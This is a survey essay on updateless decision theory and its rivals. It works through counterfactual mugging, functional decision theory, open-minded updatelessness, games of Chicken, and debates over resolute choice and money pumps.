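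This is a good reason to become an agent that will pay in future games. It does not apply to an agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, as in Nesov's version. A CDT agent in that position gains nothing by rewriting itself, because Omega has already made its prediction. The argument also depends on which probabilities the agent uses to compare procedures. The expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing under the probabilities from before the toss, but $100 lower under those from after tails. Insisting on the earlier probabilities assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

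It can also be rational to make oneself do something irrational. In an example of Parfit's that Barnett discusses, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him so irrational that threats don't work on him, and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit thinks that the man is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. Barnett replies that the later acts are rational too, because they belong to the best plan. This reply will convince only someone who already judges acts by the plans they belong to.

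Barnett argues for judging an act by the effects of the plan it belongs to. An agent that is free to choose what it does in each decision problem is in effect free to choose its plan, because a plan is just a collection of such choices. Someone who decides to take one box in Newcomb's problem also decides to be the kind of agent that takes one box, and the predictor responds to what kind of agent they are. Barnett concedes that a supporter of CDT could accept all this and still deny that the effects of the plan are relevant to the act.

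Even if an agent should choose among plans, it doesn't follow that it should pay after tails. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that compares plans but still conditions on its observations will generally do what an ordinary updateful agent does, which here means refusing to pay. UDT also requires the agent to leave its observation out of the comparison, and that requirement needs a separate argument.

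### The updateful reply

An updateful agent can agree that being disposed to pay would have made it $10,000 richer on heads, and that it would have wanted this disposition before the toss. But the coin landed tails, so nobody will receive the $10,000, and paying would only leave the agent $100 poorer. The agent already accepts that paying was a good bet, so repeating this doesn't answer its objection, which is that a bet it never made, on a coin that has already landed, gives it no reason to pay now.

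Neither side can settle the matter by saying that rational agents win, because payers win on average across both sides of the coin, while refusers win among agents that have seen tails. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz draws the same contrast for the transparent boxes. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000, but Schwarz thinks that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

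The reply gets stronger as the agent stands to lose more. Suppose that on heads Omega would have saved the agent's life, and on tails it asks to cut off the agent's hand. Before the coin is tossed, an agent that would rather lose a hand than die should plan to agree. After tails, its life is not in danger, so it would lose the hand and gain nothing. This case has the same structure as the original, so anyone who pays the $100 on principle should also give up the hand. Many people who would pay the $100 may do so because it is a small sum.

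A different worry is that updateless agents are easy to cheat. Barnett considers a psychologist who keeps tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then asks for money. A plan to pay this psychologist has no winning branch, so an agent that knows about the trick refuses. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure. Before the toss, it assigns probability *s* to Omega tossing once and honouring the result; otherwise, Omega will certainly ask for $100 and never pay out. The plan to pay then has an expected value of 5,050*s* − 100 dollars, so the agent should adopt it if *s* is above about 2 per cent.

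One could also accept the advice to pay without treating it as a result about expected utility. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the motive is something like cooperation with one's past self, which lies outside decision theory but supports the same recommendations. That would explain why paying feels like keeping a promise to someone. This reading makes UDT easier to accept by dropping the claim that the updateful agent has miscalculated.

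### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

The updateful reply relies on the payer getting nothing in return. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes that feature. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 in either case. It then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value in advance |
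|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that sees heads and takes its response to tails as given finds that paying would cost it $100, so it doesn't pay. It reasons the same way if it sees tails, so it gets nothing however the coin lands. An updateless agent pays and comes out $9,900 ahead either way. This time, an actual person is better off on the branch that actually occurred because they are the kind of agent that pays. An agent therefore loses out if it considers only what is compatible with its observation and treats its response to the other outcome as fixed.

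The table also confirms that an agent choosing among plans gets the $9,900 only if it ranks them by the value they had before the coin toss. If it has seen heads and compares the four plans by their results on heads, it will pick "pay on tails only", which is worth $10,000, and so refuse to pay. After tails, it would pick "pay on heads only" and refuse again.

However, one can explain the case without plans. The agent on heads and the agent it would have been on tails use the same decision procedure, and the coin's result gives neither a reason to act differently from the other. If the agent pays on heads, it can infer that it would have paid on tails, and so that Omega will give it $10,000. This is like playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, where one player's room has green walls and the other's has blue. An agent that reasons this way cares only about money it will actually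 receive. It can pay here and still refuse in the original counterfactual mugging, where paying would bring it nothing even if its choices on heads and tails were perfectly linked.

Defenders of plans have answered with a case in which Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. The difference could matter to the agent, so the fact that it would pay $100 no longer implies that it would pay $200. If the agent can't rely on the link between its acts, they argue, it has to compare whole plans.

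This answer is weaker than it looks, because the link need not be perfect. Suppose the agent has seen tails, and let *d* be the difference that paying $200 makes to the probability that it would have paid $100 on heads. Paying costs $200 and gains 10,000*d* dollars on average, so it is worthwhile whenever *d* is above 2 percentage points. Someone willing to pay $200 is surely much more likely to be willing to pay $100 for the same prize. An agent that saw no connection between the two acts would refuse and do worse than an updateless agent, but such an agent is hard to imagine. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is therefore good evidence that an agent should not treat its responses to different observations as independent, but it does little to show that the agent should pay for benefits on a branch that never happened.

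### Giving closed branches some weight

An agent might take a position between these two and count a closed branch for less than an open one. Suppose the tails branch has a weight of 1 and the heads branch a weight of *w*. Then *w* is 1 in UDT, because the coin was fair, and 0 in updateful theories. At Nesov's stakes, paying Omega the $100 is right when 10,000*w* exceeds 100. This holds whenever *w* is above 0.01, so paying is right at almost any weight between 0 and 1. If Omega offered only $101 instead of $10,000, *w* would have to exceed 0.99.

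Someone might accept a weight like this because they care somewhat less about people who might have existed, including the person they might have been, than about people who do exist. Under UDT, an observation cannot change how much an agent cares about each group, because the agent's utility function ranks the ways whole worlds could turn out and gives no special place to the person choosing. An agent could instead have both a concern for the world in general, which would stay the same whatever it observed, and a concern for itself, which would attach to the person it turned out to be. After tails, only its concern for the world would give it a reason to pay.

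The same number can represent doubt about the theory. If an agent gives probability *w* to the view that heads should count fully, and the rest to the view that it should count for nothing, the value of paying is again 10,000*w* − 100. A one-in-fifty chance that UDT is right makes paying worth a net $100. This calculation may give sensible advice to someone who meets Omega, but it doesn't help determine whether UDT is right.

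Partial weights also leave some of the original conflict. Before the toss, the agent gives the two sides equal weight and favours paying for any prize above $100. After tails, it favours paying only for a prize above 100/*w* dollars. If *w* is one half, it would plan to pay for a prize of $150 and then refuse when asked. Only a weight of 1 removes the conflict completely, so a compromise has to be justified by what the agent cares about, not by a wish for its plans and later choices to agree.

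### Attitudes to risk

The figure of $4,950 assumes that utility is linear in money and that the agent maximises expected utility. Without these assumptions, an agent can give heads its full prior probability and still refuse. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for agents that dislike risk as such. The agent starts with a plan's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the square of the probability, a chance of one half counts as one quarter. For a prize of *Z* dollars, the plan of paying is then worth

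−100 + ¼ × (*Z* + 100)

This is above zero only if the prize exceeds $300. An expected utility maximiser with $1,000 and logarithmic utility pays if the prize exceeds about $111. If the prize is $250, this agent and one with linear utility both pay, but the agent that follows Buchak's rule refuses. All three would pay if the prize were $10,000. But if the agent with logarithmic utility owned only the $100, no prize would be large enough, because paying would leave it with nothing on tails. So an agent that refuses Omega may still be counting closed branches.

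### Meacham, Barnett and functional decision theory

Several other theories lead an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. They differ over what a plan can influence.

In Meacham's proposal, the agent chooses a single strategy that covers every decision problem it could face. Barnett explains that the agent scores each strategy with its initial probabilities, the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence. Meacham calls this score cohesive expected utility, because an agent that maximises it always acts as it would earlier have bound itself to act. The formula allows the agent either to condition on its strategy or to intervene on it, so the theory has an evidential and a causal form. How far back an agent's probabilities should go is disputed, for UDT as well as for Meacham's theory.

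Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory keeps ordinary physical causation but intervenes on the agent's plan instead of its act. The plan is the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding, such as an AI's original source code. It causes both the agent's act and any prediction made by studying that code, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Barnett tests the theory on a version of counterfactual mugging with a cost of $5 and a prize of $1 million. If the agent treats the coin as having landed tails, it refuses to pay. If it treats the coin as still random, the plan of paying is worth $499,997.50. The formula allows either calculation, so Barnett adds a rule that the agent should not condition on anything it observes between the origin of its plan and its act.

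Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares also recommend it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function, understood as a mathematical object, had a different output. Everything that computes the same function would then change too, including a copy the agent has never interacted with. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT altered so that the agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on its observations and counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. In their description the agent chooses the whole rule, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's version it chooses only its output for the present observation, much as in UDT1.

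MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes by working out what six theories recommend. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent runs the same source code as the agent. Applying their formulas to counterfactual mugging gives the last column.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
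| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

Whether an agent takes one transparent box or pays Omega depends entirely on whether it conditions on what it has seen. The choice between conditioning, physical causation and logical consequence matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Barnett thinks is underdescribed. If two students build the players from one algorithm that a professor has written on a whiteboard, both players' acts come from that writing, and the agent should cooperate. If the students design the same algorithm independently, neither player's plan causes the other's, and the agent should treat its opponent's choice as fixed, though an FDT agent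 treats the two cases as the same.

FDT's broader notion of influence requires supposing that a mathematical function returned a different output. But a function has only one output for each input, so this supposition is a contradiction. Barnett points out that in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the rejected act would have had a wonderful result. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since people often reason sensibly about mathematical claims that turn out to be false. MacDermott and colleagues add that an experimenter can find out what an act causes by assigning acts at random, but nobody has explained how to discover what would follow if a function had a different output. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

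The substitute gives different advice in cases like the parasite problem, where something other than a prediction links the agent's choice to its prospects. An agent that follows updateless EDT leaves the kitten alone, like an ordinary EDT agent, while Barnett's agent pets it, because its plan doesn't cause the infection. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* considers a similar case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and concludes that a UDT agent would smoke. If the lesion influences the choice, it has in effect written part of the agent's program before the agent could control it. On this reading, UDT discards that part and lets the agent choose its program afresh, so the correlation disappears. A commenter on the post objects that this looks like cheating, since the correlation was part of the problem.

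## From which earlier point of view should the plan be chosen?

UDT ranks plans by their value as judged in advance. In counterfactual mugging, "in advance" most naturally means just before the coin toss. Other problems have no such obvious moment, and the best plan can depend on which moment the agent picks.

### A predictor that reads genes

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes at birth. If a CDT agent makes its plan at age twenty, or at any other age, the plan can't change its genes, so a plan to take both boxes is worth $1,000 more than a plan to take one. But if the agent adopts a point of view from before its birth, it can imagine choosing its own genes. Genes that lead it to take one box are then better,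 because the predictor responds to them by putting the million in the opaque box.

So a CDT agent that plans ahead takes both boxes if it chooses its plan from a point of view after its birth, and one box if it chooses from a point of view before its birth. It can't decide between these points of view by asking what it would have committed to earlier, because no agent can make commitments before it is born.

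An EDT agent takes one box whichever date it plans from, because its choice is evidence about its genes. A different point of view can change this agent's choice by changing what it knows. As with the transparent boxes, it takes both once it learns that the million is there, although taking one was the better plan beforehand. Cooper and colleagues use evidential values in advance, which they say are equivalent to causal values from a point of view early enough for the agent's plan to cause everything that depends on it.

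### Why not plan from the very beginning?

A plan chosen from the earliest possible point of view would capture every gain from commitment, including the one from the genes. But an agent knows almost nothing at that point, and if it never revises its initial probabilities, it never recovers from mistakes in them.

Demski illustrates this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of one half to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose plan was to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is above $4,950, refusing is the better plan. The agent then finds itself on Earth and knows that no lizard will ever pay it, but it still follows the plan and refuses Omega. Even if the probability of Lizard World were only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect. To learn what world it is in, an agent must start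 by giving some probability to many kinds of world, and these can include many like Lizard World.

In another of Demski's cases, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that pays on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, having paid $10,000.

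One remedy is to choose the plan from a point of view that moves forward in time but stays a fixed interval behind the agent, so that every fact eventually counts. With a one-year delay, the agent would pay for a year and then stop, though it would still pay when Omega tossed a new coin. An earlier decision therefore no longer applies once the agent has known for long enough the facts that the decision ignored. Demski doesn't firmly endorse this rule, and it leaves the length of the delay open. The agent also has a reason to escape the rule, because before the toss it would rather bind itself to pay forever.

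Demski also sketches a way to pay only sometimes, by treating the two sides of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. If it pays *k* times, it ends up with 500 + 10,000*k* dollars on heads and 500 − 100*k* dollars on tails. John Nash's standard bargaining rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If both would have nothing without an agreement, the product is largest with two payments, which leave $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails. But without an agreement the agent would actually keep its $500 on tails, so the tails side has no reason to accept any payment. Demski acknowledges that the heads side has nothing to offer in return, and supposes that the payments are part of some larger bargain.

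### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's sequel to counterfactual mugging, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, counting even as tails and odd as heads. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. To an agent that has not calculated the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so paying is again the better plan. Suppose the agent now proves that the digit is even.

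Omega's side of the game is hard to define because the digit could not have been odd, whereas the coin could have landed heads. If Omega had used the next digit, which is 5, it would have to work out what the agent would do if that digit were even. Nesov suggests that Omega take the agent's program, replace the part that calculates the digit with the answer "even", and run the result. A commenter replies that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if a mathematical truth were false, so the result depends on how Omega makes the replacement. For a remote digit of pi, the change might be confined to one part of the program, but to work out what the agent would do if 1 were even, Omega would have to change almost everything the agent knows about arithmetic.

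Two variants avoid this difficulty. Omega could choose at random which digit to use, so that the random choice replaces the coin. Or it could find out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, by running the program on that input. But an agent that checks the digit for itself may discover that what it was told is false.

If we grant that Omega can do this, the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives an argument that an agent with a proof should still pay. An agent that would bet on the digit at even odds today wants its later self to pay, even if that later self has a proof. To avoid any conflict with its later self, the agent would have to never change its probabilities for mathematical statements. It would then have to keep paying even when the answer had become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

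A commenter on the post resists this conclusion. A proof changes the list of possible worlds by showing that some of them were never possible, whereas seeing a coin land only tells an agent which world on the list it is in. UDT evaluates plans over a fixed list, so it doesn't settle what to do in this case, and the commenter leans towards refusing.

Another reason to doubt that the agent should pay is that the digit of pi was always fixed, whereas the result of a coin toss is open before the toss. The probability of one half reflected only how far the agent had got with its calculations. A faster agent starting on the same day might already have known the digit, in which case it would never have planned to pay. For the same reason, no agent that can do simple arithmetic would have planned to pay on the condition that 2 + 2 = 4. Whether an agent with a proof should pay therefore depends on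 how much it had calculated at the chosen point of view, and facts about pi don't determine which point to choose.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes this an explicit setting. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and chooses a plan using the resulting probabilities. It then runs the inductor for much longer and does what the plan prescribes given the better probabilities. This agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate in the short run. A shorter first run makes it pay for easier digits too, but the agent then chooses its plan while it still takes absurd possibilities seriously. Demski has no principled way to set the length. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding more stages, each deciding how the next will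 decide, but the agent still has to trust some stage to go first.

The early choice is final in this scheme. The agent can use later discoveries only if the plan allows for them. Otherwise it carries on with the plan, even if it now recognises that the plan is poor.

Commenters on several of these posts suggest a simpler proposal that treats calculations and observations differently. The agent should keep its original probabilities for physical events but use everything it has proved. Such an agent pays after a coin toss but refuses after a proof about pi. It abandons an earlier decision that rested on a mathematical error, but not one that turned out badly because of the toss. One defender accepts that the agent will lose some money to Omega this way, and thinks such games are rare. But the two kinds of information are not always easy to separate. One commenter imagines a safe whose combination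 is the solution to a mathematical problem. Whoever solves the problem also learns what is in the safe, and not knowing the contents feels just like not knowing the solution.

### Revising the starting point

An agent's initial probabilities may also leave out some possibilities. Hammond studies "enlivened" decision trees, which grow over time in ways nobody could have fully modelled beforehand. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. They are concerned about AI systems that rush into commitments before considering everything relevant.

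Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, meaning drive straight on. Alice faces a driver who predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. If she plans to dare whatever happens, the other driver swerves and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when the other driver dares, the other driver dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever happens, and expects never to crash.

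The other driver then dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are crazy and dare whatever she plans. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given this possibility at the outset, had it thought of it. If that probability is *c*, always daring is worth −10*c* and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, so Alice should switch to the swerving plan if *c* is above one tenth.

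This differs from conditioning on what she has seen. Once the other driver has dared, Alice loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she dares, so an updateful Alice would swerve whatever *c* was. If *c* is 5 per cent, an open-minded Alice keeps to her plan and crashes, for the same reason that a UDT agent pays Omega after tails.

| Alice's rule, after the other driver dares | Her act if *c* is 5 per cent | Her act if *c* is 20 per cent |
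|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new possibility | Dare | Dare |
| Revise the initial probabilities | Dare | Swerve |
| Revise them only if no predictor could exploit this | Dare | Dare |
| Condition on what she has seen | Swerve | Swerve |

Open-mindedness can be exploited. If *c* is 20 per cent, a sane driver who foresees Alice's change of mind can dare in order to make her think of crazy drivers. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both follow the best plan by the revised probabilities and avoid this kind of exploitation. They accept some exploitation, because an Alice who could never be exploited would knowingly take too great a risk of crashing into crazy drivers. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent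 loses no expected value by the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with.

On this view, an agent may revise a decision made in ignorance when it thinks of something new, but not when it merely learns how a chance event turned out. When revising, it compares only plans that match what it has already done. It therefore ignores branches closed by its own acts but still counts branches closed by chance.

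Demski goes further and would let an agent revise its starting point when it learns more about which probabilities it ought to have had. Suppose we were building an AI system to follow UDT with human initial probabilities, and had narrowed these down to two candidates. We would want the system to find out which was right and use it, rather than weight the two equally forever. Demski argues that people are in the same position with their own initial probabilities.

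This risks bringing back ordinary updating. After the coin lands tails, an agent might say that the correct initial probability of tails was 1, since that would have been the most accurate. Demski therefore needs a standard for initial probabilities other than accuracy. He suggests that a toss counts as fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence in which about half the tosses land heads and there is no other pattern the agent could exploit. That seems right for coins, but it is much less clear what sequence a driver's sanity belongs to.

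Another objection is that any departure from UDT gives an agent a reason to change itself back to UDT. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would want to keep its own decision theory either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results on when agents would want to keep each of several versions of UDT.

### Deferring to different earlier selves

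The proposals so far look for one point of view from which to judge the whole plan, but UDT1.01, a later variant of UDT, uses several. It distinguishes observations that an agent can plan for from those it can't. An agent can decide beforehand what to do if it sees heads or tails. But to make that plan, it has to estimate things like how much it gains by being known to keep secrets, and those estimates are also information that affects what it does. If it tries to plan for them too, it needs further estimates to make the larger plan, so it can never plan for everything.

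UDT1.01 therefore lets the agent decide afresh in the light of its unplanned information, but defer to earlier selves about some of the effects of its act:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as a prediction of what it will do, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self who expected to be affected.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest self who did not yet know which branch it would be on.

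After the coin lands tails, the relevant self for the heads branch is the one just before the toss. A later self would give heads no weight, and a much earlier one would have preferred to leave the commitment to someone better informed. The theory also corrects for cases where the earlier self expected later selves to overlook the special benefits of committing early.

Under UDT1.01, an earlier decision influences the current choice but doesn't determine it. Suppose the earlier self valued a policy of keeping secrets at 10 for each secret kept. The agent keeps a secret if revealing it now would gain 3, and reveals it if that would gain 1,000. It doesn't need to know on which branches secrecy helps, as long as it has a reasonable estimate of the total benefit.

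The argument for UDT1.01 relies on strong assumptions. An agent generally does better to postpone a decision until it knows more, but this can fail if an opponent can see a commitment made today and can't predict a choice made tomorrow. The method also doesn't yet work with a logical inductor supplying the beliefs directly, so it only partly solves the digit-of-pi problem.

One could instead let the agent choose how much of its knowledge to disregard. Each set of facts it might ignore corresponds to a more ignorant version of itself, which would recommend its own plan, and the agent chooses which version to follow. It should avoid a version too ignorant to work out a plan or to have recognisable preferences. It might favour a version that it shares with the selves it could have been on other branches, because they could then all follow the same plan. An earlier decision would bind the agent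 only if it came from a version worth following. But the agent has to rely on some body of knowledge when it chooses a version. If it uses everything it knows after tails, it has no reason to follow a version whose plan includes paying.

### Soto's objection and the replies

Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this difficulty is general. Letting an act depend on a piece of information helps an agent respond to the facts, but it also lets others influence the act through that information. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on all the information, the agent loses the benefits of commitment. If it doesn't, the agent is still being updateless, with whatever errors its initial beliefs contain.

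The game of Chicken shows how choosing a plan by one's initial probabilities can go wrong. Suppose neither driver can predict the other perfectly, and each can lock the steering wheel early or wait. A driver who locks it gets 0 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash, while a driver who waits expects to have to swerve and get −1. Locking is then better for anyone who thinks the other driver is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. If both start at 95 per cent, both lock their wheels and crash, although each chose the best plan by their own initial probabilities. Thinking for longer might have corrected those probabilities, but a driver may be afraid to do so, because discovering that the other is about to lock their wheel would be a reason to swerve.

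Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, since they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says that describing agents as scared to learn was partly a caricature. The agent still has to decide in advance which information its acts should depend on. That decision depends on its initial beliefs, so two updateless agents with different initial beliefs can make incompatible commitments.

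Another commenter suggests that a driver who finds that the other has locked the wheel should sometimes dare anyway, to make bullying unprofitable. If the drivers had agreed to toss a coin to decide who swerves, each would have had an expected payoff of −0.5. A driver who dares against a bully more than 5 per cent of the time leaves the bully with less than that. This works if the bully foresees the policy and shares the other driver's idea of a fair agreement. Soto points out that agents with different initial beliefs may disagree about what is fair, and that someone might even commit to punishing agents whose ideas of fairness are too far from their own.

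Soto's argument shows that UDT can't choose the starting point, because an agent would have to evaluate the candidates from some starting point. It doesn't show that UDT gives bad advice from any particular one. Soto thinks real-world agents may still find most kinds of information safe to use, and regards open-minded updatelessness as a way to look for partial commitments that are likely to do more good than harm.

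A defender of open-mindedness answers that if an agent knows of a specific danger in staying open-minded, it can take that danger into account and may then decide to commit for good. If it knows of no such danger, the defender thinks assuming one would be arbitrary. On this view, a driver who locked the wheel after three seconds' thought and can still unlock it should reconsider, unless there is a definite reason to think that other drivers will take advantage of people who reconsider.

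## Should an agent keep to a plan it would no longer choose?

In disputes about updatelessness, someone usually predicts or responds to the agent's plan. But the way an agent ranks risks can make its plans conflict with its later choices even when nobody does.

### Three agents in one tree

Suppose an agent has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If it doesn't reach the choice, it gets nothing. In advance, planning to take the sure sum gives it a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives it a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

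In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people two separate one-off choices. Most people preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 (recounted in Koch, Imai and Strzalecki 2026, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*). Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference requires the utility of $3,000 to be more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second requires it to be less. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because the second pair of options divides both chances of winning by the same number.

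An agent with both preferences likes the plan to gamble, but would rather have the $3,000 if it reaches the choice. Its choice depends on how it handles this conflict.

A naive chooser picks the plan it likes best without considering whether it will follow through. It plans to gamble but then takes the $3,000 instead.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and considers only plans it would carry out. It foresees that it will take the $3,000, so it plans to do that.

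A resolute chooser adopts the plan it likes best and sticks to it. It plans to gamble, and gambles.

The naive and sophisticated choosers both take the $3,000, but they choose differently in an example of Hammond's that Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, however, they will want to continue. A naive person becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops. The drug changes what this person wants, whereas in the money tree the agent ranks any given pair of lotteries the same way throughout and only the available lotteries change.

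### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that agents who violate expected utility theory need not abandon their plans. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks a past risk is gone in the sense that the agent has borne it, but is still relevant. An agent that reaches the choice in the money tree has survived a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing. On Machina's view, it can still compare the complete lotteries, a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, so it ranks them as it did in advance and gambles.

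Machina supports this with an example that Gustafsson (2022) retells in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The coin lands heads, so the treat should go to Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give it to her. If she considered only what she could still do, she would have the same reason to toss the coin again after every toss, and would never hand over the treat.

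In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend preferences like the mother's. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If the treat is worth 1 to a child and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.7, tossing the coin is worth 1.4 in total and choosing a child is worth 1.

Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she is counting a closed branch. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. If the outcomes include this difference, the mother can choose by considering only what she can still bring about. Hammond's theorem doesn't specify what may count as part of an outcome. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only when it can be rational not to be indifferent between them.

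This answers the parent case well, and it leaves Machina's argument about money with little support. That argument requires the past risk to matter even to an agent that cares only about how much money it ends up with. The mother cares about fairness, and an agent that takes the $3,000 treats nobody unfairly.

Regret also depends on what did not happen, so it might seem to fill this gap. Koch and colleagues study utilities that depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. With such a utility, a doctor might count killing a patient with an experimental drug as worse than failing to save one by withholding it. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected with a version of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, independently. Suppose surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed you scores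 1 point, and the reverse scores half a point. The first gun's expected score is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second's is ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so maximising expected score means choosing the deadlier gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights can be sensible elsewhere. A judge might decline to impose cash bail that would prevent the rearrest of 14 per cent of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12 per cent. They prove that such preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory if defined over complete descriptions of what every available act would have led to. The preferences can be circular if defined only over what actually happens.

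One utility function of this kind, from the economist David Bell, accounts for Kahneman and Tversky's results. It starts with the money the agent receives, adds a bonus if the rejected option would have paid less, and subtracts a penalty if that option would have paid more. For the same difference in money, the penalty is larger than the bonus. The penalty would be large for people who turn down a sure $3,000 and win nothing. Koch and colleagues apply the function to one-off choices between independent lotteries, but in the tree it produces no conflict. If the agent never reaches the choice, it gets nothing under either plan and has nothing to regret. The sure sum's advantage when the agent plans is therefore exactly a quarter of its advantage at the node, so this agent plans to take the $3,000 and does. So caring about what would have happened does not by itself give an agent a reason to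 count closed branches.

### Paying to be bound

Now suppose the agent can pay $10 at the start to bind itself to gamble if it reaches the choice, and that it still prefers the gambling plan at that cost.

| Chooser | Pays the $10? | If it reaches the choice | Its prospects in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Takes $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has to gamble | 20% chance of $4,000, minus $10 whatever happens |
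| Resolute | No | Gambles | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Resolute choice has practical appeal because the agent gets the lottery it ranked highest without paying for precommitment. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended it in 1990 as a way to avoid losses while keeping the preferences that would otherwise lead to them.

Lotito explains that McClennen divided the principle behind Hammond's theorem into separate conditions and worked out what each type of chooser gives up. Naive choosers violate dynamic consistency, because they do not carry out their plans. What sophisticated choosers do depends on whether they can settle on a whole plan with a single choice at the start or must carry it out step by step. Resolute choosers violate separability, because they choose the gamble at the node although they would take the $3,000 if the tree had begun there. McClennen thinks separability is the condition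 to give up.

Gustafsson uses a tree with the same structure to argue that the preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the agent has a ticket that gives it a 25 per cent chance of receiving the gamble. A trader offers to swap the ticket for an identical one for $10. The agent knows that if it refuses and the ticket comes up, the trader will offer it $3,000 in place of the gamble. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would accept, so refusing the first trade amounts to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. It likes that less than paying $10 for a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, so it pays. If it had refused both trades, it would have kept its original ticket and been $10 richer whatever happened.

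One could object that this was never a real option, because the agent would not have refused the second trade. Gustafsson answers that only the agent's own preferences prevented this. The payment makes sense given those preferences, so he blames the preferences.

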